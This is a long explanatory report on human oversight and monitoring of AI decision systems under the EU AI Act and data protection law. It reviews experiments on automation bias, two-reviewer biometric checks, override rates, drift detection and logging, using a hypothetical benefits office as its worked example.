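A checklist turns Article 14 into items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Auditors already use checklists, which are inexpensive. But Langer and colleagues warn that a checklist can lead people to assume oversight works when it doesn't. It is also hard to know where the list should end, since it could also cover the overseer's skills, shift length and much else.

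An experiment measures whether people detect and correct bad outputs. It requires expertise in psychology or user research, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. The organisation also has to decide whether to repeat it after every software update or change of staff. Small firms would find this especially hard. But Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

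They suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. This would save money but miss the most worrying case, in which an office ticks every box without hesitation while its caseworkers miss half of the system's mistakes. It would be better to decide when to run an experiment by the harm a missed error could do. The checklist could cover plain facts, such as whether the stop button works, and an experiment could cover automation bias wherever a mistake could deprive somebody of their income or damage their health.

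Providers could also share the cost of testing. A company that sells to fifty benefits offices could run one large experiment on its screen design, and each office could run a much smaller test with its own staff. The small tests would at least show whether an office's results were much worse than those of the large experiment.

### Two people for a biometric match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) sets a rule far more specific than the five abilities. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify the match. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone checks its owner's face.

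Whether two reviewers work "separately" greatly affects how many false matches they both confirm. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and adopts it half the time, both will confirm 5.5%. EDPS distinguishes sequential review from parallel review, in which neither person knows the other's decision. Parallel review fits the rule better. Even then, the same blurred photograph can fool both people, so the real figure will probably be higher than 1%.

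The second check also increases the number of true matches that are missed. If each reviewer independently confirms 90% of true matches, both will confirm only 81%. This trade-off is reasonable when the check protects people from false matches that could lead to an accusation.

The draft CEN/CENELEC standard has entries on technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed matches, and on reviewers' independence and competence. The best evidence for an auditor would be a log that records two separate verdicts with their times and shows that neither reviewer could see the other's verdict before answering.

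Police, migration, border and asylum work includes some of the most serious uses, and it is exempt from the two-reviewer requirement only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate for that use. The other duties in Article 14 apply even then.

Other organisations are free to adopt the same practice. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, and that the organisation record how often the overseers disagree. The benefits office could assign a second caseworker to refusals but not to approvals.

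### When does human involvement count in data protection law?

Article 14 is about whether people can intervene, while the GDPR is more about whether a person really took the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR limits automated decisions only if they are based "solely" on automated processing. AP quotes joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so an organisation can't avoid these limits by adding a person who approves everything.

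Courts have ruled similarly. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court wasn't convinced that the review was more than symbolic. That December, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though a person at the lender makes the final decision.

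Under the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

The UK data protection authority (ICO) explains the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must come before the decision takes effect. The ICO wants this review for every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

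The ICO found that many employers fall short of this when they use automated tools to sort job applicants. Most thought their managers made the decisions and the tools only helped. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager studies the candidates the tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

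The benefits office could make the same mistake with its flagged files, and it may also overlook the other 9,330. The ICO counts approving a benefit as a significant decision. If the office pays those applicants without anybody reading their files, the approvals would also be solely automated under the ICO's criteria. A UK office would then have to provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions, even though people rarely complain about an approval.

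In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2024), accepted in its advice that public bodies may use automated risk assessment to flag cases without a specific law, on certain conditions. They must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically, and have a person meaningfully assess each flagged case. The AP has since set out these conditions in a letter to the tax administration.

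Careful caseworkers alone would therefore not make the benefits system acceptable in the Netherlands. Even if caseworkers eventually clear every eligible applicant the system flags, eligible applicants who use an interpreter still face far more checks and delays than those who don't.

AP wants reviewers to be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. AP sets no minimum time per decision because the time needed depends on the context, but it warns that daily targets can leave reviewers too little time.

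AP also suggests mixing randomly chosen, unflagged cases into the reviewers' work so they can't assume every file is suspicious. This would help keep the benefits caseworkers alert, but it would be a poor way to find ineligible applications the system missed. If the office added 67 unflagged files a month, it would find about one every seven months.

If an office's caseworkers read every file properly but nobody can halt the system, the office may meet the data protection test and still fall short of Article 14. Caseworkers who do well in a forced-error test in January may still approve flags without reading the files in June, when applications pile up. So the office needs a record made at the time to show what happened in a particular case. AESIA wants the system to log its own proposal and the person's final decision, and the ICO wants a record of how the person was involved. A one-line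 note of what the caseworker checked, such as "phoned employer, job ended in March", would be much better evidence than a click.

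## How often do human reviewers catch the errors?

A note such as "phoned employer, job ended in March" is evidence that a caseworker looked into a flag, but an office can't use it to work out how often its caseworkers reach the right answer. In experiments, professionals have rejected wrong AI advice anywhere from about 20% to over 90% of the time, depending on the task and on how the AI presented its advice. They also reject some correct advice, so an office needs to know how often its reviewers reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice to work out how review affects accuracy.

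### Doctors who get bad advice

Many recent experiments test doctors, because researchers can give them cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations.

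After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three cases, the loss on the cases that contained them was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

Both groups had AI, so this trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

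That is a good trade on average, but oversight matters mainly when the AI is wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Physicians kept their answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (35%) when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because they already doubted their own answer. But it is hard to attribute so large a difference to that alone.

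An older study of mammograms found a lower catch rate. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced still fell from 82% to 46%.

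*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The resulting error rate of 7% (38 out of 560) is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it looks low beside the other studies.

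### Recruiters, lenders and judges

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they picked somebody who had done well.

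One group decided without AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The professionals followed the AI in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, according to Gaudeul and colleagues. Somebody who flipped a coin would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one. (The researchers had no separate test set, so the advice may have been better here than it would be for new applicants.)

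The biased AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led them to discriminate against Italians. The researchers had told these participants that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, so a warning alone isn't much of a safeguard.

*BiasLab* (2026) summarises another hiring experiment, in which people chose a racially biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose equally across groups. The difference from the Joint Research Centre's 55% probably comes from the design. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates, and the four qualified ones had equal credentials. Because those candidates were so similar, the AI's advice could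 easily determine who was picked. In the Joint Research Centre's pairs, applicants could also differ in income, education and interview score. Caseworkers in a benefits office are therefore likely to rely on the system most when a file could go either way.

Reliance on a tool can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. An evaluation in the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting effect.

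### Are people and AI better together?

The best overall baseline comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. People did better with AI than without it, but the combination did slightly worse on average (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone.

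The average hides a split. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone beat people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. This split matters more for oversight than the average does, because it shows what happens to an AI system's accuracy when somebody adds a human reviewer. (In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a caseworker does.)

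Two of the tasks, both from Cabrera and colleagues, used the same interface and equally accurate AI. The table lists them with two later diagnosis trials.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 2024 trial | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, 2025 trial | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |

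Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. People who could recognise birds knew when to ignore the AI, while those who couldn't recognise fake reviews overruled it at the wrong times.

In the 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, half of the 50 physicians had access to a language model. It barely helped them, although the model scored far higher alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial with 70 clinicians that used the same cases and scoring format. The AI compared its diagnosis with the clinician's, pointed out where they disagreed and commented on both. Clinicians scored 7 to 10 points higher with the AI than with conventional resources, and neither group's score with the AI differed significantly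 from the AI's score alone.

The improvement may be due to the new design, but these were different doctors, and many of them already used generative AI. A wider review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), still found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

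A more promising approach is to have people and AI judge each case separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from several people and several AI models did best, because people and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. People don't review the AI's answers in this arrangement, so they can't defer to them. For difficult files, a benefits office could similarly ask a caseworker who hasn't seen the flag to assess the application, then send any disagreement to a colleague.

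The type of task also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people chose among fixed options and gains when they created something, such as a text or image, although the gains alone were not statistically significant. This suggests that caseworkers might add more by editing the system's draft letters than by deciding whether to accept its flags. But Wang and colleagues found that AI improved the quality of clinical documentation while factual error rates stayed at about 26–36%, so better letters can still contain factual errors.

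### What review does to the benefits example

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers clear 60% of the false flags and wrongly clear 10% of the true ones. The 60% is an assumption, but it is close to the 65% of decisions in which the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues resisted wrong advice. The caseworkers would then clear 294 of the 490 eligible applicants whom the system flagged and refuse the other 196. They would also clear 18 of the 180 ineligible applicants it flagged and refuse the other 162.

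| | If the office refused everyone flagged | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants refused | 180 | 162 |
| Eligible applicants refused | 490 | 196 |
| Ineligible applicants paid | 20 | 38 |
| Precision | 27% | 45% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |

Review raises precision to 45% (162 of 358), so more than half of the refusals are still wrong. If caseworkers still wrongly cleared 10% of the true flags, they would have to clear about 96% of the false ones to reach 90% precision.

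Recall falls to 162 / 200, or 81%. It can't rise above the system's 90%, because the caseworkers never see the 20 ineligible applications that the system didn't flag. Finding those requires a separate check of unflagged files.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If paying an ineligible applicant is r times as bad as refusing an eligible one, the total harm is 490 + 20r without review and 196 + 38r with it. The totals are equal when r = 294 / 18, or about 16. At the finance ministry's ratio of ten to one, review reduces the total from 690 to 576. At twenty to one, review would increase the total from 890 to 956, and the office would do better to improve its caseworkers' judgement than to give them more files.

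Review that catches the same share of errors in every group also leaves unequal treatment in place. Half of the 490 false flags fall on the 980 eligible applicants who use an interpreter. If caseworkers clear 60% of the false flags in each group, the office still wrongly refuses 98 of those 980 applicants (10%) and 98 of the other 8,820 (about 1%). Applicants who use an interpreter are still nine times as likely to be wrongly refused, the same ratio as for false flags before review. If caseworkers clear only 40% of the false flags in that group, perhaps because the files are harder to check, its wrongful refusal rate rises from 10% to 15%.

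*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the main US food-benefit programme. In its simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed. If either rate drops to 60%, only 48% get fixed, leaving 17 jurisdictions able to reach the target through review of AI flags alone. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raises that number to 24 with weaker reviewers and 25 with a weaker AI. These success rates are assumptions, not measurements, but they show how poor review can leave as many errors uncorrected as a poor model.

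### What changes the catch rate

Errors were far more common in the experiments above than they would be in a good system. Researchers planted them in half of the recommendations in the Pakistan trial and in 12 of 50 in the mammogram study. None of the experiments tested an AI that was wrong once in 100 outputs. The EDPS expects vigilance to fall when failures are rare, so the experiments may overstate how often reviewers would catch errors in very accurate systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research more broadly for consisting mostly of theory and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

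The benefits office has the opposite problem. With 73% of flags wrong, the danger is that caseworkers get used to dismissing them.

In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a right answer for a wrong one (about 7%), but it made the resulting errors larger. An office that only counts mistakes could therefore miss the harm from a tight schedule. In benefits decisions, the size of an error might be the amount of money an applicant wrongly loses.

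The evidence for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output is weaker than one might expect. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But in the judge-first group, the AI received the clinicians' answers before giving its opinion, and the transcripts suggest that those answers influenced it. Judging first may have produced worse results here because the AI deferred to the clinicians.

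Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer does not guarantee that reviewers will catch its errors. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all judged first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports more success in a newer trial, which used accuracy information from outside the system. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval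 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Other models can probably spot planted errors more easily than errors that all models tend to make. The benefits office could try something similar by showing reviewers whether a simple comparison of declared income with the tax record agrees with the flag.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gain was 5.0 points for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation and 2.5 points for those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

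The details don't really support the conclusion that reasoning helps people catch errors. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. With the ranked list, they followed a wrong first suggestion 63–80% of the time. The step-by-step advice was also right more often, in 80% of cases against 75% for the bare diagnosis. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the researchers found no significant benefit when they kept only cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong. Some of the gain therefore probably came from more accurate advice rather than better checking.

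How easily a person can check an explanation may matter more than how detailed it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. By that measure, pointing out the €400 gap between declared income and the tax record is a better explanation than listing 30 weighted factors.

Explanations may also work better when people find out afterwards whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that only 10 had given participants such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, they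 did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Caseworkers in a benefits office get little feedback on their decisions. They may hear about a wrongful refusal if the applicant appeals, but they will probably never hear about an ineligible applicant they approved. If the office already has a second person recheck a sample of decisions, showing caseworkers the results would take very little extra work.

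**Accountability.** Evidence on accountability is thinner. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had money at stake and still made poor use of helpful advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. So it matters what an organisation holds its reviewers accountable for. If the benefits office investigates every cleared file that turns out to be ineligible but never looks at refusals, its caseworkers will soon learn that refusing is safer for them.

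### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies can do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who will check it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

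The benefits example shows how this could happen. The office could not defend a system that refused people automatically if 73% of its flags were wrong. With caseworkers reviewing the flags, the office can call the system a screening tool while still refusing 196 eligible people a month. When one of them complains, the office can say that a caseworker made the decision.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the problem with blame. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take control, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, which was testing the car. The operator was supposed to be watching the road, but Uber had designed a job that required staying alert with almost nothing to do.

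Green wants to put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion from their experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They want organisations to stop relying on individual overseers and monitor the outcomes that people and AI produce together.

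One reply to Green is that reviewers have information the model lacks. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said much the same about themselves, but they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant. The reply is convincing when a reviewer adds a fact, such as a job that ended in March, and much less so when she adds an impression. The caseworkers' one-line notes would help an office tell facts from impressions.

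Another reply is that human review protects people's rights regardless of its effect on accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit can explain her circumstances to a caseworker and object to the decision. Experiments on catch rates can't refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on how many errors reviewers catch. But it only justifies giving people access to a reviewer who listens and can change the outcome, not using a bad system. A caseworker who spends four minutes on a file without contacting the applicant does little for the applicant's rights.

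Defenders of oversight can also argue that bad design causes much of the trouble reviewers have catching errors, and newer trials partly support them. Doctors scored better when they were shown where they disagreed with the AI or given a second opinion on its reliability. These trials lasted about an hour or covered a handful of cases, so they can't show whether the gains last through months of routine work.

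The evidence since 2021 shows that reviewers catch a fair share of errors, and sometimes most of them, so Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. His objection to assuming that oversight works has held up much better. Catch rates vary so much that a provider or an office can't justify a system by saying that someone will check it, unless they have measured how well that person does so. None of these experiments tests the institutional question of whether oversight rules lead agencies to buy worse systems.

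Review is most likely to improve accuracy when people are better than the AI at the task or can look up information it doesn't have. Checking benefit flags is one such case, since most flags are wrong and a phone call can settle many of them. When the AI is clearly better and reviewers see only the same information, as with the fake hotel reviews, their changes will probably make the results worse on average. Reviewers may still be useful for hearing appeals and noticing when the system breaks down.

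## How is accuracy checked once a system is in use?

An accuracy figure describes one version of a system, tested on applications from one period, and it becomes less reliable as conditions change. The benefits office may redesign its form, or a recession may bring in applicants with work histories that the system has rarely processed. Engineers call these changes in the inputs *data drift*. In *concept drift*, the inputs look the same but the right answers change. If parliament raises the income limit in April, some applications that would have been ineligible in March become eligible, but the system will keep flagging them until somebody updates it.

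When the COVID-19 pandemic began, for example, many US hospitals were using a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% after the first COVID-19 cases, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021). Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but a count of alerts can't show how many.

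### Who has to look

*Article 72* of the AI Act, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider to look for such changes by running a *post-market monitoring* system. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the product's performance for as long as it is in use, rather than just wait for complaints. The effort can be proportionate to the risks, and the provider must set out its monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

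The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the duties start for stand-alone systems, so a careful provider will probably have to draft its plan before seeing the template.

The deployer must also monitor the system and report problems, and it holds most of the evidence. The software company may be able to count its system's flags, but only the benefits office learns what the caseworkers found in the files. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant", but neither gives the provider a firm right to monthly figures. The two organisations would do better to agree in their contract which counts the office sends and how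 often.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a deployer must suspend a risky system whether or not it can reach the provider. AESIA's guide to post-market monitoring (2025) is too lenient because it describes suspension as something a deployer does when it can't contact the provider.

### What goes in the log

Monitoring starts with a record of what the system did. AESIA's guide to records (2025) lists what a log entry usually contains, including the time, the model's version and settings, the input data, the output and the user. The benefits office should add what the caseworker did. An entry might show that version 3.2 gave application 5118 a score of 0.31 and flagged it at 10:42 on 2 June, and that caseworker 7 dismissed the flag at 11:05 after phoning the employer. The log also needs entries for unflagged applications, or nobody can sample them later.

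The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN/CENELEC opened it for formal comment on 28 May 2026 and list 30 May 2027 as its publication date. It requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system. Its examples of loggable events include changes in inputs, data quality, security status and the "accuracy of AI predictions". The absence of an expected change is also a loggable event, for example if applications surge every January but one year they don't.

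Unlike the other items in that list, a change in accuracy can't be detected by the software alone. The software can record its inputs and outputs automatically, but somebody has to supply the right answers before it can detect a fall in accuracy.

The draft defines traceability, in the context of the Act, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. The provider answers a set of questions about each hazardous situation, starting with whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must arrange for the logs to be kept long enough for people to identify the harm and trace it to its source.

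How long logs are kept could matter a lot in benefits cases. Suppose an applicant loses her flat after a wrongful refusal and wins her appeal ten months later. If the office deleted its logs after the Act's six-month minimum, nobody could establish whether the system had flagged her or which version was running. An office with slow appeals should keep its logs longer, but it will need to justify that under data protection law.

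### From the log to an alarm

The benefits office can continuously monitor some warning signs without knowing which of the system's outputs were correct. In one of AESIA's examples, a smart insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640, and the monitoring system alerts its supervisors. The benefits office can count the flags its system raises each day. If a new form increased wrong flags from 490 to 900 a month, the total number of flags would rise from about 34 to 54 a day, and a supervisor could notice within days.

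Some of AESIA's example ranges for triggering alerts are too wide to be useful. For a system that receives text, the example input averages 6.8 tokens (words or parts of words) and the acceptable range is 1 to 100, so the average could grow fourteenfold without triggering an alert. For raw accuracy, the example range is 85% to 100%, so a benefits system that had stopped flagging anybody would score 98% without triggering an alert.

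Limits that are too narrow, by contrast, cause false alarms. AESIA's annex lists 27 indicators, from recall to server temperature. If each independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, at least one would go off in nearly a quarter of months, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

To check accuracy itself, the office needs experienced staff to establish ground truth by re-examining a random sample of flags, preferably without seeing the first decision. With 300 rechecked flags, or 100 a month for three months, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The caseworkers' decisions, which the office already has, are not reliable enough for this purpose. If caseworkers clear 60% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, as assumed earlier, they uphold 358 of the 670 flags. Measured against those decisions, the system's precision would appear to be 53%, about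 twice the declared 27%, even though the system had not improved.

AESIA also recommends keeping a history of test results. In its example, a system scores 99.8%, 99.6% and then 99.2% against a minimum of 98%. Each result passes, so the decline shows only in the history. This is good advice, but here too the number of cases affects whether a decline can be distinguished from chance. If each test had 1,000 cases, the errors rose from two to eight, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time.

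The Act uses phrases such as "without undue delay" for the response, and the office has to turn them into names and hours. Its plan might look like this:

| Signal | Alarm limit | First response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in a month | Below 600 or above 740 | Supervisor looks for a changed form, rule or version, and calls the provider | Next working day |
| Rechecked flags that are right | Under 22% of 300 | Provider investigates, and the supervisor gives caseworkers the new figure | One week |
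| Outputs on a fixed set of test files | Any unexplained change | Provider finds out what changed | Same day |
| Signs of serious harm to applicants | One credible case | Head of office suspends the system and informs the provider and the authority | At once |

### The cases nobody looks at

None of these checks is likely to reveal a fall in recall. If recall dropped from 90% to 80%, the system would miss 40 ineligible applications a month instead of 20. Flags would fall from 670 to 650, well within the normal range, and precision would barely change.

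The office's records make this worse because its caseworkers open only flagged files, so every refusal on record is a case that the system found. Recall calculated from those records would be 100%, however many ineligible applications the system had missed. Other fields also have incomplete records, but they lack outcomes for the people they rejected. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, and an employer can't see how well rejected candidates would have done in the job.

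The office can look for missed cases by checking a random sample of unflagged applications, say 500 a month. At 90% recall, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged applications are ineligible, so the sample contains 500 × 20 / 9,330 = 1.1 of them on average. At 80% recall, it contains 2.1. The table gives the chance of each result.

| Missed cases found | At 90% recall | At 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 12% |
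| 1 | 37% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 36% |

The office is quite likely to find one or two whether or not accuracy has dropped. If it raised an alarm at three, it would have a false alarm about one month in eleven and would miss the drop nearly two times in three. To have an 80% chance of noticing the drop within one month, with few false alarms, it would have to check about 4,500 files, almost half of those the system didn't flag.

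If the office pools its monthly checks over a year, it will have checked 6,000 files and should find about 13 missed cases at 90% recall and 26 at 80%. An alarm set at 20 missed cases would have a 4% chance of going off falsely and an 89% chance of catching a drop that lasted all year. However, pooling can delay detection. If recall fell halfway through the year, the total would still include the months before the drop, and the chance of an alarm at year's end would be slightly below 50%.

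**Sampling near the cut-off.** Missed cases often score just below the cut-off. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged applications contain 15 of the 20 misses. If the office checks 400 of those and 100 of the other 8,330, it should find about 6 missed cases a month. If recall falls to 80% and the new misses are spread the same way, it should find about 12. With the alarm set at 11, the office has about a two-in-three chance of noticing the drop within a month, while still checking only 500 files.

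This is a big improvement, but it works only when the new misses score near the cut-off. If people start forging a document that is new to the system, their applications may get very low scores, and the 400 files near the cut-off would look the same as before.

For that reason, the office should keep checking some random files regardless of their score, though it shouldn't expect quick results. If all 20 new misses had low scores, checking 100 random low-scoring files a month would find 3 or 4 missed cases in a year, compared with fewer than one before the change. It is probably best to use the files near the cut-off to look for problems each month, and to review the results from the random files each year for problems the monthly checks missed.

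AESIA suggests a related method for its staff-promotion example, where nobody can easily tell whether the system was right to pass someone over. The employer puts a *control sample* of employees through the old manual procedure, then compares the results with the system's. An advantage is that the people deciding haven't seen the system's output. However, the system can agree with the human-resources team and still be wrong, and the comparison reflects any prejudices the team has.

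Random checks also burden people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, nearly all of whom are eligible. The office can reduce this burden by paying first and checking afterwards. But random checks fall on everyone equally, unlike the system's flags.

### Why the override rate misleads

Many offices will want to use a measure that is easier to collect, such as how often caseworkers overrule the system. This figure belongs in the log. VDE's summary of a companion ISO/IEC draft standard lists human intervention as one of three triggers for a log entry, along with routine operation and automated monitoring. AESIA's list of indicators on user actions includes logins, session lengths and clicks, but not overrides. However, the override rate can make a less accurate system look more accurate.

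In a normal month, the caseworkers dismiss 294 false flags and 18 true ones, an override rate of 47%. If the new form raises the number of false flags to 900 and the caseworkers work as well as before, they dismiss 558 of 1,080 flags, or 52%. The override rate rises by five percentage points, while precision falls from 27% to 17%.

But they now have 60% more files to read. If rushing makes them dismiss only half of the false flags, or 468, the override rate falls to 43%. A manager who watched only the override rate would conclude that the system had improved, even though wrongful refusals rose from 196 to 450 that month.

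The rate also doesn't reflect missed cases, because nobody can overrule a flag that the system never raised. Sudden changes in the rate are still worth investigating, as are differences between caseworkers, such as when one person dismisses 5% of flags and her colleagues dismiss half.

### Systems that learn from their own decisions

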